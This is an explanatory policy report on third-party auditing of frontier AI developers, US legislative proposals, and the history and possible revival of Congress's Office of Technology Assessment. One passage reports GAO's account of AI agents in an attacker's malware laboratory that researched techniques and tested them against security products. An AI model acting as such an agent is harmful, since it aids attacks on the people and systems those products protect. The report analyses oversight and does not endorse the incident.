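In a third-party audit, an organisation that is neither the developer nor the government examines the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 by a group of more than 40 researchers, sets out the most detailed plan for such audits. Several of the researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI models and might gain from a larger market for audits, but they are frank about how much auditors cannot yet do.

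The proposed auditors would verify a company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. Their audits would cover misuse by attackers, unintended behaviour by models, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company, because an unreleased model can cause harm if the company uses it carelessly or someone steals it.

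The plan grades audits by how much confidence they can support, using four AI Assurance Levels:

- **Level 1** matches the best current practice. Auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about particular systems. The researchers recommend it as the baseline for all frontier developers.
- **Level 2** needs more access to non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and takes in risks across the company. The researchers recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
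- **Level 3** takes still less on trust and examines more of the company's systems and processes. It is not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.
- **Level 4** would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It is not yet feasible either.

Auditors should get more access at higher levels of audit. Depending on the audit, they could interview staff and examine a model's internal workings, records of how the company trained it and used its computing power, and minutes of safety decisions. Companies could protect their secrets by showing some material to only a few auditors, on company premises and under strict confidentiality agreements.

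Because auditors cannot yet reach the fourth level, no audit available in 2026 can rule out a determined attempt to deceive the auditor. A clean report at the first level means that competent outsiders found no problem in what the company let them see. Such a report is useful to a government, especially if most errors are honest, but it doesn't prove that the company has hidden nothing.

Audit findings can also go out of date. A developer may adjust a model or connect it to new tools soon after an audit, and the researchers warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each report to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. Auditors would periodically review matters that change slowly, such as company governance. A new release or serious incident would trigger another review, and automated checks would run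 between reviews.

### Who pays the auditor

Companies usually pay for their own financial audits, and AI developers would pay for their safety audits in the same way. This gives an auditor who wants the contract renewed a reason to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. It also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits but does not choose one.

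A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked matters a great deal. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, which the researchers ran with the state's environmental regulator. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less.

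The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the source of the money mattered by itself. Technicians could also return to a chimney and measure the same pollutant with an accepted method, whereas nobody has an equally settled way to measure how dangerous an AI model is. A central fund would be fairly easy to copy for AI, but repeat checks would require people who can test frontier models and don't work for the auditor.

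### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns the AI company xAI) signed an accord on AI safety. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised to adopt internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and set up board committees to study the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It is voluntary, although its text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law later. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it a self-regulatory framework.

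The accord originally had no dates. After a meeting with the companies on 3 December, the White House announced that each would form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, says the companies are also to announce by that date how they will introduce controls that keep models from accessing digital systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have a board committee review compliance by then.

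The companies can therefore meet the first deadline by signing a contract. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Companies may also hire them a month before the internal standards for the controls have to exist. If a company writes a weak standard, its auditor could truthfully report that the company meets it.

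Under the accord, the auditor's report goes to the company's own board, and the announced commitments don't require the company to publish it or give it to the government. Directors may well act on the report, since they could face lawsuits if they ignored a clear warning, but a legislator deciding whether the controls are adequate might learn only that an audit took place. The accord could still help by creating demand for auditors and giving them experience inside companies that have never had an external safety audit. Congress could later require disclosure of what the auditors find.

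### What three proposals in Congress would add

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models, but they differ in who would examine the models and what the government would see for itself.

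Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies most on private organisations. It would require the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and submit to independent audits and verification. The July 2026 version separates verification from auditing. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, a licensed verification organisation would judge whether a developer's framework was adequate for reducing catastrophic risk, and an auditor would certify that the developer followed it. This would correct a weakness in SB 53, which lets a company comply fully with an inadequate framework. The government would receive both sets of conclusions and depend on them for much of what it knew.

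The July version gave whistleblowers no way to report violations, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. A June draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, had included a section on whistleblower protections.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Officials would have a strong bargaining position because they could withhold approval until they had the evidence they wanted, but independent verification organisations would still do the testing. In September, Schiff had praised the idea of independent monitors working inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*.

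The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would give the government the most direct access. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal or external deployment, so they would see models that never reach the market, which officials under SB 53 know only from companies' summaries. The government would first have to find these evaluators. The draft would also make incident reporting compulsory, according to a statement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three proposals but criticise the 18-month delay before most measures take effect.

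### Is disclosure enough?

Supporters of disclosure can make a good case that a government needs few experts of its own. Once a company has published a safety framework, academics, journalists, insurers and competitors can study it at no cost to the state. A company that must summarise its risk assessments has to carry some out, and the summaries create a record that a court can use later. Ziosi adds that the filings will produce evidence for better laws, which is valuable when legislators know too little to write detailed rules.

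The argument works best for public documents. The quarterly summaries of internal risks that companies send to California's Office of Emergency Services are confidential, so academics and journalists cannot help check them. If the office's staff miss a problem, probably nobody else outside the company will see it. The office is best known for responding to fires and earthquakes, and its new work requires very different skills.

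If ten companies had to file, the office would receive about 40 summaries a year, which one person could read. Interpreting them would be much harder. Suppose a company reports that a new internal model is no better than the last one at troubleshooting virology experiments. The result might come from an easy test format, as with OpenAI's card for o3. An analyst would have to know that a harder format existed, realise that the company hadn't used it, and then persuade the company to rerun the test or share its data, because SB 53 entitles the office only to the summary.

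Comparing companies' reports raises similar problems. If one company reports six incidents in a year and another reports none, the second may be safer, or it may monitor its models less closely or define an incident more narrowly. Officials who assumed that fewer reports meant a safer company could punish the company that monitored most closely, and other companies would learn to monitor less. To avoid this, the agency would need to know how each company monitors its systems, and preferably have staff who have done such monitoring.

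California has begun to hire people with relevant experience. One contributor to the Carnegie study now works at the Office of Emergency Services. Two others, a writer and an adviser on the study, have gone to Anthropic and OpenAI. So even under a law that relies on disclosure, the state competes with developers for the same small group of specialists.

### Could private auditors supply the expertise instead?

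Private auditors have advantages in that competition. They can pay above government scales, hire without a long civil-service process and work for clients in several countries. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the FRONTIER Act would use the expertise and greater capacity of private specialists, leaving the Commerce Department to set licensing criteria and step in when a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Auditors may also provide some protection from politics. A president could press a government testing body to approve a favoured company's model or find fault with a critic's, but would have more trouble pressing several independent firms.

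But private capacity is also scarce. *Frontier AI Auditing* identifies increasing the number of auditors quickly, without losing quality, as one of the most urgent problems to solve. Six companies will be looking for auditors before the end of December, and the profession barely exists. Some of the best-qualified candidates will have worked for the companies they would audit.

Licensing doesn't remove politics either, since an administration that wanted to protect a company could license lenient verifiers or threaten strict ones. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, argues that competition would make verifiers improve their methods, and that the government could revoke the licence of one whose work "does not hold up in the field". Competition would have this effect if customers wanted rigour. But if developers choose their own verifiers, some will prefer a firm that is quick,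 cheap and unlikely to object.

To revoke a licence, the government also needs evidence that the verifier was wrong. To find that evidence before a disaster reveals the error, it would have to re-examine some of the models that verifiers had approved, much as the technicians in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of American public companies. The government would approve this body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This could keep the checks at some distance from elected officials, but both the body and the officials who approved its standards would need technical staff.

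The June draft behind the FRONTIER Act seems to reflect this. According to a Q&A from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISSI (then called CAISI), the Commerce Department centre that tests AI models. The centre would have tested frontier systems itself and run the audit and verification system.

A government could use auditors for routine checks of every large developer, while a public team repeated a sample of the auditors' tests, followed up whistleblowers' complaints and investigated serious incidents. This could save a good deal of money, since the team would need fewer people than an agency that tested every model. But its members would have to be good enough to spot a weak audit, and they would need legal access to the same models and records as the auditors.

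An excellent audit can show a legislator whether one company's safeguards work as promised. She would still have to judge whether the standard is strict enough and how it compares with other policy options.

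## How did the US Office of Technology Assessment work, and why was it closed?

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) compared policy options on technical subjects for Congress. It began full operations in 1974, produced about 750 reports and papers, and closed in September 1995 after Congress stopped funding it. Members of Congress who want better advice on AI are now working on a bill to bring the office back.

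### From Bartlett's complaint to the 1972 act

In 1963, Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees took advice from the scientists who would spend the money. To address this, he introduced a bill to create a Congressional Office of Science and Technology, but it never reached the Senate floor. Representative Emilio Daddario took up the problem that autumn as chairman of a new House subcommittee. According to *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle, 1995), Daddario wanted independent advisers and also hoped for early warning of the harm that new technologies might do, especially to the environment.

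Critics nicknamed technology assessment "technology arrestment" and "technology harassment". Larry Ruff, an economist, told the subcommittee that societies were too complex for any committee to work out the effects of technology, even past technology, and that Congress would do better to charge polluters a fee. Daddario replied that he had no intention of regulating every gadget. From then on, he and his allies talked less about steering technology and more about giving Congress its own information.

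When the House debated the bill to create the office in February 1972, the Iowa Republican H.R. Gross called it "one more boondoggling board" and asked why the government's auditors couldn't do the work. Representative Chuck Mosher had argued earlier in the debate that auditors examine a decision afterwards, while this office would try to anticipate its consequences. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, worried that the president would control the office. The bill gave it an eleven-member board with four legislators and four members of the public whom the president would appoint, and by Brooks's count the president could command seven votes to four. The House accepted his amendment to fill the board with legislators, then passed the bill by 256 votes to 118. A large majority of Democrats supported it, and Republicans split 76 to 79.

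### Who controlled the office

The final act gave the board six senators and six representatives, with three from each party in each chamber, so neither party could outvote the other, whichever controlled Congress. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate. The board appointed the director for six years and could remove him sooner. The director sat on the board but had no vote.

OTA also had an advisory council of ten outsiders, plus the heads of the audit agency and the Congressional Research Service. The council could review OTA's work only when the board asked, and the board seldom wanted its ideas. At their first joint meeting, Mosher warned the council that Congress would rebel if OTA seemed to be making policy. The council's chairman, Harold Brown, resigned in 1975.

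The even split didn't keep politics out at first. Senator Edward Kennedy was the board's first chairman, and conservatives suspected that the office worked for him. According to the Federation of American Scientists, board members had their own aides on OTA's staff. *O.T.A. Caught in Partisan Crossfire* (Norman, 1977) describes the office as "a battleground for partisan politics" by the time Daddario, its first director, resigned in 1977. The quarrel was more about how the office operated than about the quality of its studies. The next director, Russell Peterson, drew up his own list of subjects that needed attention. The board disliked this independence, and he left after about a year.

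John Gibbons, a physicist who took over in 1979, surveyed committees every year about their needs. The board stopped choosing staff and advisory panels. The office became calmer and better respected, but it had largely given up the early-warning role that Daddario first imagined.

### From a request to a published report

The chair of any congressional committee could request a study, either for themselves or on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. The board could also start one, as could the director after consulting the board. Other members of Congress could not, although in practice any member could ask for a briefing or a shorter paper. The office's staff also suggested subjects to committee aides, who might then send in a formal request.

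*Reassessing the Office of Technology* (Warner, 1984), a critical paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, gives one of the fullest descriptions of how OTA approved and ran its projects. Staff wrote a proposal, and the board considered whether the subject mattered nationally, whether Congress had real choices to make and whether OTA could add anything. Board meetings averaged less than an hour because aides had usually settled disagreements beforehand. A small team then ran the project, typically a director, a senior analyst and a research assistant.

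Each major study had an advisory panel of 12 to 20 people, including scientists, engineers and representatives of industry, labour and consumers. The office chose people who disagreed. A panel usually met three times to criticise the work, but it didn't have to reach a consensus and had no veto. According to OTA's *The Assessment Process*, the office kept full responsibility for the conclusions. This let the team hear opposing views without bargaining over each sentence.

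The team hired contractors from universities and industry for much of the research. As many as 75 to 100 outsiders might comment on a draft. The director then received the text with a memo listing the main criticisms and the team's responses. If he approved the text, both went to the board, which usually took about two weeks. A full report ran to 200 or 300 pages, took one to two years and cost $500,000 on average.

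OTA published nearly everything. The act allowed it to release any study unless security law prohibited release or the board chose to withhold the study on grounds taken from freedom-of-information law. In practice, Congress and the public received finished reports at the same time, according to The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?*. This meant that a chairman who had requested a study couldn't quietly suppress findings he disliked.

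The reports set out options and left the choice to Congress. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, later explained that many members don't want to be told what to do but do want a trustworthy account of the pros and cons. George Brown, a Democrat on the board, thought the office should at least be able to name the best option. Richard Sclove, who studied OTA for the Wilson Center, argued that analysts make value judgements when they decide which effects and options to include, and that OTA's neutral style could hide those judgements. Leaving out a recommendation doesn't solve that problem, though a panel of people who disagree is more likely to notice a missing option.

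### Money, staff and output

Congress gave OTA $2 million in fiscal year 1974 ($8.6 million in 2019 dollars) and $21.3 million in fiscal year 1995 ($33.4 million in 2019 dollars). According to the Congressional Research Service, it capped the permanent staff at 130 in 1978 and at 143 from 1985 until OTA closed. Temporary staff brought the total to about 200. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, two-thirds of them were researchers, and of those researchers 58% had doctorates and about 40% had come only for particular projects. This let the office bring in specialists on nuclear waste one year and on farm policy the next.

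*OTA Emerges as Nonpartisan Player* (Reppert, 1988) reported that in 1988 the office was conducting about 30 assessments at a time and starting 15 to 20 new projects a year. Accounts differ on how many outsiders took part. The office itself put the number of panellists and workshop participants at nearly 5,000 a year. *In Memoriam* (Houghton, 1995), a tribute by the board's last chairman, the Republican Amo Houghton, gives at least several hundred a year, and as many as 1,500 in some years. A few projects involved many more people, nearly 15,000 in the case of a mid-1970s study of offshore energy.

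### The first assessment: generic drugs

OTA's first study examined whether generic drugs, the cheaper copies of brand-name medicines, work in the same way as the originals if they have the same active ingredient. Drug manufacturers and government experts had given Kennedy's health subcommittee contradictory testimony, and the senators couldn't settle the question. Kennedy, who also chaired the OTA board, asked the new office to investigate.

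The advisory council was supposed to comment on proposed studies first, but it wasn't due to meet for another month. Senator Ernest Hollings called the delay "ridiculous", Daddario gave way, and the board approved the study without the council. By 1974 the study was nearing completion (Environmental Law Reporter, 1974).

The report came out in July of that year. Its panel of medical scientists concluded that federal standards did not ensure that two versions of a drug were bioequivalent, meaning that they deliver the same amount of medicine to the body at the same rate. The panel also called for an official list of interchangeable products. The Food and Drug Administration later published such a list, and in 1984 Congress passed a law that lets a generic onto the market if its maker shows that it is bioequivalent to the original. OTA deserves only part of the credit, since regulators did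 another ten years of work between the report and the law.

According to The Scientist, OTA's reports only occasionally had a clearly identifiable effect on Congress. In his tribute, Houghton, a friend of the office, mentioned its contributions to debates on the Clean Air Act and the Superfund programme for cleaning up toxic waste, as well as a climate study that helped Congress evaluate more than 131 pieces of legislation. Helping members evaluate a bill does not necessarily change their votes.

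### The missile defence dispute of 1984

In March 1983 President Reagan called for research into a defence against Soviet nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars". OTA expected questions from Congress, so it hired Ashton Carter, a former OTA employee then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study weapons that would destroy missiles from space soon after launch. Two senators, a Republican and a Democrat, asked for his findings in time for a hearing in April 1984.

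Carter (1984), in *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, judged a perfect or near-perfect defence so unlikely that neither the public nor the government should count on one. It would have to stop almost every warhead, because even a few could destroy American society. The Soviet Union could also respond to every design then under discussion.

The Soviet Union could respond by building missiles that finished burning sooner. The American MX missile burned its engines for about three minutes and reached an altitude of 200 kilometres, which gave a space weapon some time to hit it. Studies for the Pentagon had shown that a missile of about the same size could finish burning in under a minute, at 80 to 90 kilometres, if it carried 25% less payload. A defender would then have a third of the time, and some beams could not reach that far down into the atmosphere. The Soviet Union could also attack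 the satellites, or use bombers and cruise missiles instead. Carter left open whether a partial defence might be worth having, since that depended on what the government wanted it to achieve.

The Pentagon formally asked OTA to withdraw the paper, alleging "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". Gibbons sent the paper and the Pentagon's criticisms to three outside experts. They praised Carter's work, and Gibbons refused to withdraw the paper.

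Warner set out the case against the office that November. He accepted that Congress needed independent analysis and found OTA's quality controls about as careful overall as those of its sister agencies. But this paper had not gone through most of them. As a background paper, it didn't need the board's approval, and it cost $29,700, just under the $30,000 that the director could spend alone. Board members received it one day before its release. Journalists and politicians then quoted it as the official view of OTA.

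Warner also argued that Carter was a poor choice of author, because Carter had worked with the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed the programme. Warner thought all three reviewers were unsympathetic to missile defence too. In his acknowledgements, Carter thanks Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general and one of the three reviewers, for helping with the research, which lends some support to the complaint about independence.

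The most serious charge was that OTA had published secrets. Carter had seen classified material, including briefings on an X-ray laser, and the paper went through only an informal security check. A scientist at the Livermore weapons laboratory wrote that it revealed ideas never published before. Carter maintained that the important features of these weapons were based on well-known physics, much of it publicly discussed for 20 years. The FBI did not investigate, and Kunkle concludes that the charges did not hold up. But the Pentagon was reportedly reluctant to press them because it would have had to identify the sensitive passages in public, so outsiders could never fully test the claim.

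OTA's answer to the main technical question held up. Peter Sharfman, who managed the project, told Reppert in 1988 that the paper's main findings had become conventional wisdom that even the missile defence organisation would accept. By then OTA had published a full assessment, requested by committees in both chambers. Representative Les Aspin cited the assessment when he questioned the $26 billion research programme, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congressional Study Raises Questions on ‘Star Wars’*. The newspaper's *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work* reported that OTA concluded in a further study that the system would probably "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time the country needed it, largely because there was no foreseeable way to write software reliable enough for it.

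OTA didn't win over every critic by being right. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms called its work on missile defence "both pernicious and distorted". Warner wanted the board to approve every publication, the relevant agency's comments to appear as an appendix, and panel members to be able to publish dissents. These changes would have protected the office better than its technical record did. But he also suggested letting an advisory panel veto a report that it considered biased, which would have let a few determined opponents suppress an unwelcome finding.

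### Two limits in the law that matter for AI

Congress wrote into the 1972 act that OTA "shall not, itself, operate any laboratories, pilot plants, or test facilities". This did little harm to a study of missile defence, because Carter could work from physics and the Pentagon's own research. It would matter more for a frontier model, whose abilities can't be calculated from its design. The ban covers only facilities that OTA operates itself, and the act lets OTA hire outside organisations and borrow staff from executive agencies. It could therefore pay a university to test a publicly available model, but it would still need its own experts to judge whether the test was any good.

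The other limit is that companies, unlike executive agencies, don't have to give OTA the information it asks for. The board can compel a company by subpoena, but only if a majority of its members vote to issue one. That means seven of the twelve legislators, so at least one member of each party has to agree. The board can subpoena witnesses, books, papers and documents, so it could obtain a developer's records of past tests. But the act doesn't mention any power to make a company run new tests or let officials use an unreleased model.

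When Congress passed the act, the rival experts it worried about most worked in executive agencies, and the act required those agencies to cooperate with the office. An office with the same powers today would get information more easily from the Pentagon than from an AI company.

### How Congress closed it

Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections and promised a smaller government. The House spending bill for 1996 gave OTA no money. Houghton proposed a compromise amendment that would have moved OTA into the Congressional Research Service, cut 50 of its 190 jobs and reduced its budget from $22 million to $15 million. According to the Congressional Research Service's history, the amendment failed, but the Senate committee report it quotes states that the House adopted it. Sternberg, who interviewed the agency's surprised director at the time, also reports in *OTA, Fighting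 For Its Life In Congress* that it passed the House.

The attempt to save OTA then failed in the Senate. Hollings, who had been impatient to start the first study, offered an amendment to keep the office open, but the Senate set the amendment aside on 20 July 1995 by 54 votes to 45. Negotiators from the two chambers agreed to end OTA's funding, as COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995) reported. OTA closed on 29 September, with more than 30 reports still to be delivered.

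### Which explanation fits the record?

Ron Packard, the Republican in charge of the House bill, said OTA duplicated other agencies. He admitted the office had "good, solid professionals" but thought they could do the same work elsewhere. The Senate committee disagreed and warned that a merger would substantially harm the Congressional Research Service. Senator Daniel Inouye pointed out that the audit agency employed auditors and accountants, while the research service was busy answering members' requests.

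Later events support Inouye, since the other agencies did not readily take over the work. Congress briefly requested more studies from the National Academies, then returned to its earlier level, and the audit agency didn't publish its first technology assessment until 2002. But this also suggests that few members missed OTA enough to replace it. In a later encyclopedia entry, *Office of Technology Assessment*, Kunkle partly blamed the office's caution. He argued that by presenting itself as a neutral supplier of information, OTA had made itself hard to distinguish from the much larger research service.

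The complaint that OTA was slow was fair. Full assessments took about 18 months, three-quarters of a two-year Congress. A committee that requested one in March of its first year would get the report in September of the next, two months before an election. Robert Walker, a Republican who had chaired the House science committee, said that too many reports came well after the decisions. OTA tried to make up for this with briefings and interim papers, and at its busiest its staff testified to committees more than once a week. Some of its reports also stayed useful for years, such as a 1975 study of tanker safety that it reissued in 1990, after the Exxon Valdez oil spill. But that was little help to members who needed an answer before a vote.

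It is harder to tell how much perceived bias contributed to the closure. Republicans remembered OTA's ties to Kennedy and its work on "Star Wars", and a 2004 article in *The New Atlantis* said they opposed its return mainly because they believed it was biased. Yet several Republicans who knew the office well defended it. Senator Ted Stevens, who had warned in 1984 that Gibbons might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of OTA, joined Houghton in trying to save it. Harry Reid, a Democrat, called it "a luxury". Suspicion of bias probably made the office easier to cut, but it doesn't explain who supported it and who opposed it.

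None of these three complaints was new in 1995. Members had worried about duplication before the office existed, and about bias and usefulness since the 1970s, while its budget kept growing. But the new leaders of Congress were more determined to make cuts. Closing OTA would save little, since its $22 million was only about 1.3% of the $1.7 billion House bill for running Congress. According to R Street's *Fact Sheet*, the Heritage Foundation granted that OTA did useful work but argued that closing it would make eliminating other functions "far easier". It let leaders who wanted to shrink other agencies show that they had cut one of Congress's own first.

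The drive to cut the budget explains when OTA was closed, but not why Congress chose it over its larger support agencies. The Federation of American Scientists has the most convincing explanation, which is that too few members had ever used OTA. The 1972 act helped cause this by letting only committee chairs and the board request full assessments, and only 31 members served on that board in the office's history. A newly elected representative in 1995 might never have asked OTA for anything, whereas the Congressional Research Service answered questions from every office.

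The federation gives no count of users, and Houghton's figure of 30 to 60 committees and subcommittees served each year shows that demand was considerable. Hollings's amendment would have survived the vote if five senators had switched sides, and a broader group of users might well have supplied those five votes.

Congress stopped funding OTA but never repealed the act that created it. U.S. Code (2001) still printed the statute six years later, with a note about the terminated staff. To reopen the office, Congress would need only to fund it and refill its board and advisory council. Unless Congress also amended the act, the new office would start with the same ban on test facilities and the same short list of people who could request a study.

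## Who advises the US Congress on AI now, and would a new office do better?

Congress now gets most of its independent technical advice on AI from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the Congressional Research Service, the National Academies, and scientists and engineers on fellowships in congressional offices. In October 2026, five members of the House introduced a bill to reopen the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) as the Congressional Office of Technology. The new office could answer members' questions faster than GAO completes a study, and both parties would run it jointly. But it would learn little more about unreleased models unless Congress gave it powers that OTA lacked.

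### What replaced OTA

After OTA closed, Congress gradually added technology assessment to GAO's duties, starting with a pilot in 2002. According to the Congressional Research Service, GAO published 16 technology assessments from 2002 to 2019, slightly less than one a year. OTA started 15 to 20 projects a year in the late 1980s. In 2019, at Congress's direction, GAO created a dedicated office called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics (STAA). It had 49 analysts, and GAO announced plans to expand it to 140.

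The Congressional Research Service works much faster and covers every subject Congress legislates on. An aide who needs to know how two AI bills define a frontier model can ask one of its analysts and may have an answer within days. But the analyst will normally work from published evidence and may have several other subjects to cover.

The National Academies are private non-profits. Congress can commission studies from them, and their committees can include some of the country's leading researchers. The 1863 charter of the National Academy of Sciences requires it to investigate any scientific subject when a government department asks, with the government paying its expenses.

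Fellows are the advisers closest to the drafting of bills. Scientific societies and non-profit organisations pay them to work for a member or a committee, usually for about a year. A fellow with a doctorate in machine learning can object to a bad definition during a negotiation. But each fellow works for one office, so other members have no reason to treat the advice as neutral. Most fellows also leave just as they have learned how Congress works.

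A member with a question about AI therefore has to know which of these people to ask. When members don't know, or don't get an answer in time, company lobbyists are available to advise them. Sen. Luján's office warned in its summary of an earlier revival bill, the *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023), that gaps in lawmakers' expertise make it easy for corporations to take over the advisory role.

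### GAO's cybersecurity assessment as a test case

GAO's November 2026 assessment of AI and cybersecurity is a good example of the best advice on AI that Congress currently gets. GAO relied on documents, interviews and a multi-day meeting of experts. It sent the report to "congressional addressees", a label that doesn't show which committee, if any, asked for the work.

GAO found that attackers use AI to write more convincing phishing messages, make deepfakes, and attack faster and more accurately. Defenders use it to analyse network traffic and find flaws in source code, but they struggle with poor data, high costs, a shortage of skilled staff, and rules that have not kept up with the technology.

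GAO's summary described two incidents to show what attackers can do, citing "industry reporting" for both. One was the February 2026 attack with stolen passwords. In the other, in June, an attacker built a malware laboratory and used AI agents in it, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The agents searched security research for new techniques, tested them against security products and reported the results.

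Security companies see many attacks that no government agency does, so GAO was right to use their accounts. But many of these companies sell protection against attacks, which gives them a reason to publicise the most alarming cases. Two incidents are also too few to show how common such attacks are. GAO's experts identified insufficient data sharing as a key challenge, and one of GAO's policy options is to improve the sharing of threat information. If Congress took up that option, GAO's next assessment could draw on better evidence.

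GAO drew its four policy goals partly from executive orders, national strategies, federal laws and its own list of high-risk government programmes. Seven of the 16 options concern managing AI security tools. One of these would restrict autonomous AI in consequential functions until it is certified. Another would have organisations keep a fallback, such as a simpler rule-based program or a manual procedure, in case an AI system fails. Of the remaining options, four cover gaps in guidance, three cover gaps in research and two cover gaps in the workforce.

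The assessment does better on credibility than on the other two tests of useful advice. GAO consulted people from government, industry and universities, and set out the opportunities and drawbacks of each option. The assessment's main weaknesses are that it relies on industry accounts and that GAO did not test any models itself.

Its legitimacy is a little weaker. Because GAO starts from goals the government already has, it is protected from the charge of making policy but is less likely to raise a question that officials have overlooked. The experts at the meeting came from government, industry and academia, whereas OTA's panels usually included representatives of labour and consumers too. Those groups might have had views on AI tools that monitor employees' network traffic, for example.

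The assessment does worst on salience, at least for Congress. GAO wrote its options for "policymakers", a group in which it includes agencies, standards organisations and companies as well as legislatures. Most of the options would help an official decide how to buy and supervise AI security software. None of the 16 headings deals with whether the government should approve, audit or inspect frontier models, which was the central question in the three major proposals then before Congress. A legislator would have learned a good deal about the threat from the assessment, but little that would help her decide how to vote on those proposals.

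### The 2019 study that set OTA aside

In 2018 Congress ordered a study of whether it needed a separate body to advise it on science and technology, and whether such a body would duplicate existing services. The Congressional Research Service commissioned the study from the National Academy of Public Administration (2019), a non-profit that advises on how to run government.

The academy recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service. It also proposed a small Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor and a council to coordinate the work. It did not evaluate reopening OTA, because Congress had been building up GAO's capacity since 2002.

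That was a large omission, because OTA was the obvious example of the separate body Congress had asked about. The study therefore supports giving GAO and the Congressional Research Service more resources, but it can't show that they would serve Congress better than a revived OTA. Senator Luján's office has since cited it to support reviving OTA, while the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created to study biotechnology's effect on security, has used it to argue for the adviser's office.

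In July 2026, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology published draft bills for two alternatives to a revived OTA and was looking for members to sponsor them. The *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would create the adviser's office. The adviser would come from either the Congressional Research Service or STAA, and the deputy from the other. They would answer members' questions, help committees recruit specialists and hold monthly briefings with industry leaders contributing. According to the commission's fact sheet, the office would mainly direct members to existing experts and do its own research only when no one else's remit covered the question.

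This would be a cheap way to help members find the right person, but the adviser would have little protection from politics. The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate, who normally belong to the majority party in their chambers, would appoint the adviser, and either chamber could dismiss the adviser by resolution. OTA's director, by contrast, answered to a board split equally between the two parties.

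The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would instead enlarge GAO's role. It would give STAA its own legal basis for ten years and up to $13.4 million a year. Any member could ask STAA for help, including classified briefings, which would be useful for subjects such as the cryptographic weaknesses that AI companies disclosed in December 2026. STAA could appoint AI specialists outside the usual civil-service rules and take on fellows for up to two years. The head of GAO would have to grant its staff "complete research independence".

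### What the bill for a new office would do

Members of Congress have tried to revive OTA for much of the time since it closed. The Center for Study of Responsive Law's fact sheet *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)* lists attempts by Representative Rush Holt and others, and by Representative Mark Takano in every Congress from 2015 to 2024. They came closest in 2019, when the House voted to give OTA $6 million, but negotiators left the money out of the final act. A separate bill that year to rename and reform the office had the support of 51 Democrats and one Republican but died in committee, according to LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2019).

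Takano introduced the latest version, H.R. 10946, on 29 October 2026, with the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrats Don Beyer, Sean Casten and Bill Foster as fellow sponsors. In their announcement, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, 2026), Casten said he felt able to evaluate energy technologies but could not claim the same expertise in cybersecurity. Obernolte hoped that better advice would help Congress address complex problems "without unnecessarily hindering innovation". His support matters because conservatives once suspected that technology assessment was a way to hold technology back.

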